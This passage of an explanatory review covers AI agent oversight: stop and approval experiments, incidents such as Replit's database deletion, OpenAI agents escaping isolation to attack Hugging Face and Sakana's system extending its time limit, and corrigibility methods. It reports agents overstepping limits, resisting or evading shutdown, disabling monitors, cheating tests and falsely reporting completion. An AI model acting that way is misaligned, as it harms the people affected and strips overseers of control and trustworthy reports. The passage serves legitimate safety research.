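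The test records only a model's immediate response, because the researchers block any task commands it issues. It detects open disobedience, but an agent that had finished the harmful step before the request, or had left a process running that would continue without it, could pass by agreeing to stop. Biyani and colleagues also point out that an agent that manipulates its operator into never asking for a shutdown would score as fully compliant.

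### Acting before approval

Besides responding to stops, agents often have to wait for permission. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do so in 1,800 simulated runs with five models and 16 kinds of work, including refunds, procurement and software releases. Each task came with limits. For example, an agent could prepare a change to a live system, but a named person had to approve it. They varied the time pressure, whether the agent could still see the limits, and whether it had a forbidden action available. The agent always had a permitted way to proceed.

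The first study covered six kinds of work. When a forbidden action was available, agents broke the limits in 55% of runs if they could no longer see the limits and in 9.3% if they could. Time pressure made much less difference. The second study used ten other kinds of work, all under time pressure and with a forbidden action available. Agents that couldn't see the limits broke them in 62% of 250 runs, and agents that could see them never did.

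Limits can disappear when a long task produces more text than the agent's software keeps. The software then replaces the earlier text with a summary, which may record the goal and progress but leave out what the agent mustn't do. On four of the ten kinds of work, agents broke the limits in 87% of runs when the summary omitted them and in none when the summary kept them.

Some of the zeros in these results are more informative than others. Ying and colleagues report no violations in 300 runs in which the limits were visible and no forbidden action was available, with a 95% interval reaching 1.26%. (This is slightly above the 1% calculated earlier because their interval is two-sided.) But the agents had no chance to break the limits in those runs, so this zero isn't evidence of restraint. The 250 clean runs with a forbidden action available are evidence of restraint, though they are consistent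 with a failure rate as high as about 1.2% on those ten kinds of work. On the first six kinds, agents that could see the limits still broke them in 28 of 300 runs, so keeping the limits visible doesn't prevent every violation.

In some of the violations, the agent acted first, taking an irreversible step before a required approval. In others, it openly disobeyed, publishing something after a stop signal. In one such run, the agent reported that a software release was on hold and published it on its next turn. The experiment varied what the agent knew about its limits and never compared an approval with a refusal, so it doesn't measure the effect of the human decision. But where the agent acted irreversibly before anyone answered, the order of events alone shows that the answer could no longer matter.

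The study also shows that a decision can become idle even when the agent isn't trying to bypass anyone. If software drops "wait for the release owner" from a summary, the agent still has a goal and a tool but no reason to wait. The release owner may not know this has happened.

### Replaying a run with a different decision

Unlike the other studies, *ReplayRCA* compares how often an agent succeeds with and without an intervention. In this benchmark, Canale and Soulis (2026) simulate the back office of an online shop, where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and send emails. They can restore a run to its exact state before any step, replace the agent's action with another, and let the same agent continue five times. They also replay the agent's own action five times from the same point, because the agent might have recovered without help. They measure the effect of the intervention as the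 difference between the two success rates.

In one failed run, seven of the thirteen models that proposed corrections fixed the problem by replacing the email the agent had sent. The agent then succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one in five when it sent its own email again. An eighth model changed the step before the email, and the agent failed every time. When the agent repeated its original action at that step, it succeeded in three of five continuations.

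In a second experiment, a supervisor watched each run, saw every irreversible action before it took effect, and could replace one action per run. The five supervisors raised the success rate by 30.6 to 45.5 percentage points on the 62 runs heading for failure. Their average effect on the 25 runs heading for success was less than one point. They rarely intervened on those runs, and when they did, the agent usually completed the task anyway.

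So a single intervention had a substantial effect when the agent was making a mistake, though it could still fail to change the outcome. One supervisor often intervened early by making the agent read a document it had skipped. Canale and Soulis suggest that this left the later decision to the agent, which could then repeat its mistake. An agent can undo a correction in this way without preparing for it in advance.

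All five supervisors were AI models, and the prompt describes the supervisor as an AI. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a person would notice the same mistakes, choose equally good corrections, or keep up with an average of 17 decisions per run. The two best supervisors produced about 5,900 and 8,700 tokens (words or pieces of words) per decision, more than most people could write in the time a busy agent would allow. The experiment also doesn't test whether the agent would obey a supervisor, because the simulator replaced the agent's action without giving it a chance to refuse.

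### Incidents outside controlled experiments

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database during a code freeze, according to a Tom's Hardware report that Ying and colleagues cite. A code freeze is a standing order not to make changes, so the agent acted against a decision someone had already made. If the order was still in the agent's context, the agent openly disobeyed it. If the order had dropped out of its context, the incident resembles the simulated runs with missing limits. In either case, one incident doesn't show how often agents violate such orders.

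A larger incident followed a year later, which *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) summarises from reports by OpenAI and outside investigators. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation got onto the internet during an internal test of hacking ability, with some safeguards reduced. About 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days after Hugging Face had stopped it.

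The agents crossed a boundary that OpenAI had set in advance, which is consistent with open disobedience of a standing limit. But Perez's summary includes no request that a person could have refused, and no stop order that the agents ignored. The one stop in the summary worked. Perez quotes OpenAI's statement that Hugging Face's "security team and agents detected and stopped the activity". The agents acted before anyone at OpenAI intervened, but that isn't enough to show that they made a particular decision idle.

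An older case is easier to classify. In 2024, Sakana AI was testing a system that automates research, and users could limit how long an experiment ran. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, quote the developers' report that when experiments ran over the limit, the system tried to extend the limit instead of shortening the experiment. In doing so, it openly disobeyed a limit set in advance. Where the attempt succeeded, the experiment would have run to the end whatever limit the user had chosen.

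In many other incidents nobody tried to stop the system, so there is no decision to examine. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept. Where people had the chance to stop an AI agent but didn't, they usually lacked the technical means. Those cases show a lack of control, but not that an agent's policy caused it.

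None of these experiments or incidents is a clear case of equalised options or a deliberate backup. This is weak evidence that agents don't use them, because none of the experiments was designed to find either. To find equalised options, a tester would have to let the agent write the choices a person sees, then check whether any of them avoids the agent's preferred outcome. To find a backup, the tester would have to let a stop take effect and keep watching the outcome. The closest thing to a backup is a violation Ying and colleagues call "false completion", in which an agent reports that it has finished while activity it should have contained continues. False completion alone doesn't show that the agent arranged for the activity to survive a stop.

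### Slow review and poor interfaces

A person's decision can also fail because of how the company organises the review. Suppose an agent shows the supervisor an invoice and pays it after one minute unless she objects. She can stop the payment if she judges the invoice in 30 seconds, but not if she needs four minutes, even though the agent follows the same policy in both cases. The company can find out whether speed is the problem by holding every payment until she answers. If the money still leaves after she says no, the cause is in the agent or its tools.

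If her stops work but she approves faulty invoices without reading them, the problem is with her choice. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current agents make this likely. They describe people who must use the agent for their own work while also approving its actions, and who stop paying attention after too many requests. These people are supposed to check plans, reasoning and tool calls that appear faster than they can read, on screens that weren't designed for checking them. Relying on the agent can also weaken the skills they need to catch its mistakes. This position paper reviews earlier research, so it doesn't measure how many oversight failures come from these causes.

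In the Hugging Face incident, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to the investigation that Perez cites. Someone who read one every ten seconds without a break would need about eight days to finish. Even a stop button that worked perfectly would have been of little use to a reviewer who was still reading the first day's messages.

Passi and Singh, who studied coding agents in a computational biology laboratory, similarly argue that pause buttons and approval prompts help only if the user knows what the agent can do, can see what it is doing, and has enough control to act in time. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT's agent mode in 2025, it told users "you're always in control" because the system asks permission before consequential actions. A permission request gives the user that control only if the agent waits for the answer and the user can tell what she is permitting.

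A company can test the agent and the reviewer separately. It can test the agent by issuing stops at random and checking whether they take effect. To test the reviewer, Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in the agent's work to see whether she catches them, or tracking whether she spends less time on each review while approving just as much. They warn that this monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that a company could misuse the data to judge her performance.

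Over time the two problems can merge. Mitchell and colleagues argue that if developers train an agent on users' approvals, approvals from tired reviewers reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The next version may then be harder to review. They present this as a risk and have not measured it in a deployed system. If this happens, poor review will have changed the agent's policy, and a better interface alone won't reverse the change.

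## Can the requirement be trained into an agent or proved of it?

An agent that gains nothing by avoiding a stop may still make stops useless. Suppose a payment agent can speed up its work by starting one of two helper agents. One checks for stop orders, and the other is slightly faster because it doesn't. If the payment agent doesn't care whether its supervisor stops it, it has no reason to talk her out of stopping it. But it still chooses the faster helper for its speed, and that helper keeps making payments after she says stop.

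### Planning as if nobody will ask

Utility indifference, the earliest method that Carey and Everitt review, compensates the agent for being stopped. The designers write two scores, R^N for doing the normal task and R^S for shutting down when asked. If the human asks for shutdown, the agent receives

R^S + E[R^N | H=1] − E[R^S | H=0],

which on average equals what it scores when nobody asks. (The printed algorithm has R^N as the first term, but the compensation cancels only with R^S.) Everything to do with the stop then drops out of the agent's early choice, D1. It maximises E[R^N | H=1], its task score in the cases where nobody stops it.

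Suppose the task score is 110 with the faster helper and 109 with the one that checks for stops. The designers also subtract a penalty k if any part of the system keeps running after a stop. If the agent uses the faster helper and is stopped, it loses k but receives 110 + k in compensation, so it still scores 110. With the other helper it scores 109, however large k is.

Carey and Everitt's Proposition 16 says when utility indifference works anyway. For a suitable penalty, it produces a policy that is cautious, keeps the human vigilant and obeys the requests she actually makes, provided that:

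- every plan that is best when nobody asks for shutdown keeps the human vigilant
- every such plan leaves the agent able to shut everything down when she does ask
- both instructions remain possible whatever the agent does
- shutdown never leaves the human below the neutral level on average, whatever the agent does.

The faster helper breaks the condition that everything can be shut down. So the proposition assumes the problem doesn't arise, and the method does nothing to prevent it.

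An agent that maximises the conditional average E[R^N | H=1] has a reason to influence which orders the supervisor stops, even though there is no penalty for being stopped. Suppose half of the agent's orders would score 100 and half would score −100, for an average of 0. If the agent can get her to stop exactly the low-scoring ones, the average over the rest is 100.

### Planning for the stop as well

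Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, closes that loophole by replacing conditioning with intervention. The agent maximises

E[R^N | do(H=1)] + E[R^S | do(H=0)].

The agent plans for both answers, and nothing it does beforehand can change how much each one counts. With a penalty of k, the faster helper now scores 110 − k and the helper that checks for stops scores 109, so the agent chooses the helper that checks whenever k is above 1.

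Proposition 17 assumes only that at least one obedient policy exists and that, for every large enough penalty, the best-scoring policies are cautious and keep the human vigilant. The result is full shutdown instructability, which covers imposed requests as well as those the person would make anyway. The agent no longer has to be able to obey after every plan it might prefer, because the penalty makes it look for a plan that preserves this ability. Human vigilance is still an assumption, and it fails in Example 25, where the indifferent agent manipulates people into silence.

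The penalty k may have to be very large. In the proof, it must exceed 2η/p, where η is the best available task score and p is the chance that a disobedient policy keeps the system running after an imposed stop. With η = 110 and p equal to one in a million, k has to be more than 220 million. The model contains finitely many policies, so some finite penalty is always enough. But in training, an agent that fails to stop that rarely would almost never incur the penalty, so the engineers would have to find the failure some other way.

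The choice of what R^S penalises determines what the method protects. If R^S penalises a system that keeps running, the agent can pay at nine and shut down at noon without penalty. A company could instead subtract k whenever the supervisor refuses and the money leaves anyway. This would penalise paying early, offering the supervisor only plans that include payment, and keeping a backup, because each leads to payment under do(H=0). The task score would still reward the agent for paying when she approves, so both approval and refusal would affect whether it pays.

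An agent that treats her answer as if somebody had set it from outside ignores useful information in that answer. In the earlier example, 20 of every 100 invoices are faulty, but only 2 of the 74 she approves are. Suppose the agent can't read invoices and is offered insurance that refunds an $8,000 payment if the invoice turns out to be faulty. On an approved invoice, this insurance is worth 2/74 × $8,000, or about $216. A causally indifferent agent values it at 0.2 × $8,000 = $1,600, because it treats the approval as imposed and therefore unrelated to the invoice's quality.

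### Constraints that need the person's values

Carey and Everitt's own algorithm is more direct. It picks the policy with the highest task score among those that are obedient, are cautious and keep the human vigilant. If any such policy exists, the one it picks is shutdown instructable by definition.

Carey and Everitt then object that a designer would need the human's true utility, U, to apply the vigilance and caution constraints. A designer who had U could simply build an agent that maximises it, and would have much less use for instructions. People also want to be able to correct an agent partly because its designers may have got U wrong. They mention substitutes that don't require knowing U exactly. For caution, designers can favour actions with small or reversible effects.

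Obedience doesn't depend on U, and neither does a requirement that the supervisor's decision affect the payment. Somebody has to decide that payment is the outcome that matters, but nobody has to say how good or bad each payment is. A designer could therefore restrict the agent to policies for which

P(Y=1 | do(H=1)) − P(Y=1 | do(H=0)) ≥ 0.95.

The difficulty is then obtaining the two probabilities. Carey and Everitt's algorithm takes the corresponding figures as given for every policy it considers, including policies that nobody has run.

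Nayebi pursues a similar aim through rewards, using five ranked scores. The top-ranked score is +1 if the agent waits for the human's answer and −1 if it acts without one. The baseline for the off-switch score is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at that step, so the agent loses no points for leaving a broken switch broken. It loses points for weakening the switch only if it predicts the effect. Nayebi also proves that when the learned scores are slightly wrong, the upper limit on the chance of a violation rises in proportion to the error.

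### Why useful agents tend to care about the button

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) explains why ordinary training is unlikely to produce an agent that leaves the shutdown decision alone. In the model, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Thornley proves that an agent that prefers to keep running will reliably try to prevent the press, and one that prefers to be shut down will reliably try to cause it. The proof has six conditions, including that the agent thinks one step ahead, has consistent preferences, wants better chances of the outcome it prefers and has no objection to interfering with the button as such.

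Suppose running is worth 10 to the agent and shutdown is worth 0. If the agent does not interfere with the shutdown button, the chance of a press is 50% and the agent's expected value is 5. If interfering cuts that chance to 20%, the expected value rises to 8.

An agent that didn't care whether it ran or shut down would have no such reason, but a useful agent can rarely be so neutral. Thornley imagines an agent whose job is to discover facts. Its run can be short, ending in an early shutdown, or long, and in either case it might discover from 0 to 5 facts. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer when the runs are equally long. If it can also rank any two runs, allowing ties, each short run can tie with at most one long run. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, so the agent is indifferent in at most 6 pairs and has a preference in at least 30.

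Interfering takes time and resources, but even an agent with little patience may be willing to give these up. Suppose an agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, which takes little patience. Thornley shows that it would give up today's 50 facts to prevent a shutdown tomorrow, if this let it discover 101 facts before shutting down later. More patient agents would give up more, and agents usually need patience to be useful.

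In Thornley's model, pressing the shutdown button always works, so the theorems concern the agent's influence on the decision to press it. The same arithmetic applies if the agent can influence whether a press works. If the chance of a press stays at 50% but the agent makes only 40% of presses work, its chance of being shut down is again 20% and its expected value is again 8. An agent that wants to keep running therefore has as much reason to make the button less reliable as to stop people from pressing it, unless one requires it to give up more than the other.

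Designers could train the agent to dislike interfering, but Thornley doubts that this would give much assurance. The agent might learn to avoid only the kinds of interference it met in training, or its dislike might be too weak to stop it from taking an unusually good opportunity to interfere. In 2024, nobody understood AI systems well enough to rule out either problem. Thornley is also exploring agents that don't rank some pairs of outcomes, not even as ties.

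### Letting the agent refuse for free

In *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026), Hudson objects that agents built on Thornley's idea can perform worse and may not reliably accept shutdown. Hudson's alternative starts from the thought that an agent has no reason to put effort into preventing a request it can refuse without losing anything.

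The designers therefore give the agent a free option to refuse any request to shut down or change its goal. They estimate how well each action would serve the original goal if the agent refused. The agent receives this estimate as its reward when it selects the action, whether it refuses or accepts, and it gets a small bonus δ for accepting. It cares only about this immediate reward:

reward = Q(action, refusing) + δ if it accepts,

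where Q is the estimate.

In Hudson's example, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal. The direct route passes a tile that may request shutdown, and a detour passes a button that disables the tile. In the table, the goal is worth 32 points and loses 5% of its value each step, the tile requests shutdown 90% of the time, and δ is 8, as in one of Hudson's experiments. The route lengths of 10 and 14 steps are invented.

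| What the agent does | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuses shutdown | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| Detour to the button, refuses | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| Detour to the button, accepts | 15.6 | 23.6 |
| Direct route, accepts shutdown | 1.9 | 27.2 |

Under the original goal, the agent does best by refusing, and if it couldn't refuse, it would go to the button. After the transformation, it takes the direct route and accepts. Hudson proves that the transformed agent does as well as the original until the first request arrives, provided that the original goal places no value on its own preservation and that the world responds to the agent's actions in the same way whatever the agent's goal is.

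Hudson tested the method on grids with one authorised shutdown tile and one unauthorised tile, using 64 training runs for each type of agent. With both tiles active, the transformed agents accepted authorised shutdown in 89% of runs, close to the 90% maximum. None of the alternatives reached 10%. Agents that Hudson had hard-coded to accept every authorised request couldn't disobey one, but in 62.5% of runs they disabled the authorised tile beforehand to avoid receiving one, and none ever shut down through it.

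The same thing happened in a fruit-picking experiment, where picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered a change of goal. Supervised and unsupervised unripe fruit were equally common, but in an environment with plenty of fruit, the hard-coded agents picked an average of 5.15 unsupervised unripe fruit per run and 0.33 supervised ones. The transformed agents didn't avoid supervision in this way. A large reward for being updated worked almost as well, although agents trained with it often passed up ripe fruit to pick unripe fruit under supervision.

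Hudson also tried the idea on three language models using only a prompt. The models had coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and Hudson told them that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. When their goal was to pass the tests and they knew they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. When the prompt gave them the transformed goal, they disabled it 1% of the time but still cheated 92% of the time, so the prompt made them accept oversight without improving their conduct. No one has tested whether training would instil this acceptance more robustly.

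These experiments measured whether agents avoid or refuse requests, not whether an agent that accepts a stop has already arranged something that defeats it. The reward formula suggests that an agent could do this, because Q is calculated as if the agent will refuse. On that assumption the faster helper is still worth 110 and the other 109. Hudson extends the method by penalising actions that create agents without the same property, but the designers have to list those actions, and the penalty wouldn't cover a standing order at a bank, which isn't an agent. Hudson also notes that the method gives an agent no strict reason to avoid preventing a request when preventing it doesn't lower the agent's reward, that actions can prevent shutdown as a side effect, and that an agent may do serious damage before anyone asks it to stop.

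| Training method | Acting first | Equalised options | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Discouraged only if it hurts the task | Discouraged only if it hurts the task | Discouraged only if it hurts the task |
| Causal indifference, with a penalty if the system keeps running | Discouraged only if it hurts the task | Discouraged only if it hurts the task | Discouraged if it keeps an agent running |
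| Causal indifference, with a penalty if the money leaves after a refusal | Discouraged | Discouraged | Discouraged |
| Constrained optimisation | Ruled out only if it breaks caution | Ruled out only if it breaks caution | Ruled out if an agent survives the stop or it breaks caution |
| Nayebi's ranked scores | Discouraged | Not directly discouraged | Discouraged if the agent predicts that it weakens the switch |
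| Corrigibility transformation | Discouraged only if it hurts the task | Discouraged only if it hurts the task | Discouraged if it hurts the task or creates a listed type of agent |

Only the version of causal indifference that names the payment covers all three, because its score includes what happens to the money when she says no.

### Checking a policy against a model

A reward makes some behaviour more likely, but a company might want a guarantee. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of high-risk systems should have to provide one. Its approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then checks that the system meets the specification within the model, and issues a certificate that others can audit. The guarantee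 can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

They don't think tests alone are enough, because testers can miss serious failures and because conditions can change. A self-driving car's clean record, for example, might mean less once other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them.

For the payment agent, "the supervisor's decision is not idle" could become the following specification:

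- Outcome: Y = 1 if any money for the invoice leaves the company, by any route.
- Horizon: 30 days from her decision.
- Contexts: the invoice is sound or forged, and the bank is working or out of service that day.
- Minimum effect: for every context c, P(Y=1 | do(H=1), c) − P(Y=1 | do(H=0), c) ≥ 0.95.

Like the earlier measure of power, this difference can be negative, so an agent that inverts her decisions fails.

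Suppose the agent pays the invoices the overseer approves unless it finds them forged. After a bank outage, it also pays every sound invoice that is still unpaid. One transfer in a hundred never goes through. The verifier runs the policy in all 16 combinations of four contexts, two decisions and two transfer outcomes, then adds up the probabilities.

| Context | Paid if approved | Paid if stopped | Effect | Meets the minimum? |
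|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound invoice, bank working | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 | Yes |
| Sound invoice, bank outage | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | No |
| Forged invoice, bank working | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Forged invoice, bank outage | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

The check has found a backup, since the agent pays sound invoices after an outage even when she had stopped them. Averaging over all sound invoices would have hidden this. If outages affect 2% of them, the average effect is 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.97, which passes. Once the engineers make the agent look for a stop before it catches up on payments, the effect after an outage rises to 0.99.

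The forged invoices fail the requirement because the agent won't pay them even if she approves. If the company wants the agent to behave this way, it can require only that her rejections prevent payment in those contexts, for instance that P(Y=1 | do(H=0), c) be no more than 0.05.

### When the model leaves something out

The corrected agent passes, but the proof covers only the agent in the model. Suppose the real agent has left a standing order at the bank that pays any invoice she stops. If the model doesn't contain the standing order, the verifier calculates an effect of 0.99 when the true effect is about 0. It makes the same mistake if a helper agent keeps paying and the model contains only the main agent. And if the model begins at noon with the money still in the account, it can't represent a payment that the agent made at nine.

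Even in a complete model, a badly chosen outcome can let an agent meet the requirement when it shouldn't. Suppose the company defines Y as "the $8,000 invoice is paid in full". This outcome is too coarse because it treats paying nothing and paying $7,999 as the same, so an agent that responds to every stop by paying $7,999 would pass. An outcome can also be too fine. If Y records the date of payment, the agent that offers only two payment plans will also pass.

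Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the problem of missing effects. In their definition, the world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. When the effect is a difference between two probabilities, being cautious means using the lowest plausible chance of payment after an approval and the highest plausible chance after a stop. Suppose nobody can rule out a standing order, but the engineers are confident that the chance of one is at most q. The guaranteed effect is then about 0.99 − q, so the agent passes only if q is 0.04 or less. If the engineers can't justify a figure that low, the company can revoke the agent's permission to create standing orders.

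A sceptic could object that the people who write the model are the ones who failed to think of the standing order, so the model may omit it too. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that tests also depend on strong assumptions. A written model at least lets an outsider look for omissions, though the outsider can't tell from it whether any remain.

Scale is another obstacle. With 30 yes-or-no features instead of two, there would be more than a billion contexts, and an agent built on a language model responds to whatever text it reads. Nayebi proves that no procedure can decide, for every agent that somebody might have tampered with, whether it will ever violate the safety conditions. Such a procedure could also decide whether any given computer program ever finishes, which is known to be impossible (the halting problem). Nayebi also shows that checking becomes tractable over a fixed number of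 steps, so a 30-day limit helps in principle, but that result doesn't make it practical to check a large language model.

The company may not need to prove anything about the agent's policy, because the guarantee that Dalrymple and colleagues describe applies to an agent together with the hardware and software around it. If the bank rejects every transfer that lacks the supervisor's signature, engineers can verify the signature check, which is a much smaller program. Then no money leaves the account without her consent, whatever policy the agent follows, and she can decline to sign either of two payment plans. The proof still assumes that the agent can't sign for her and has no other way to spend the company's money. It also doesn't show whether her approvals lead to payment, but that is easier to find out because suppliers complain when they aren't paid.
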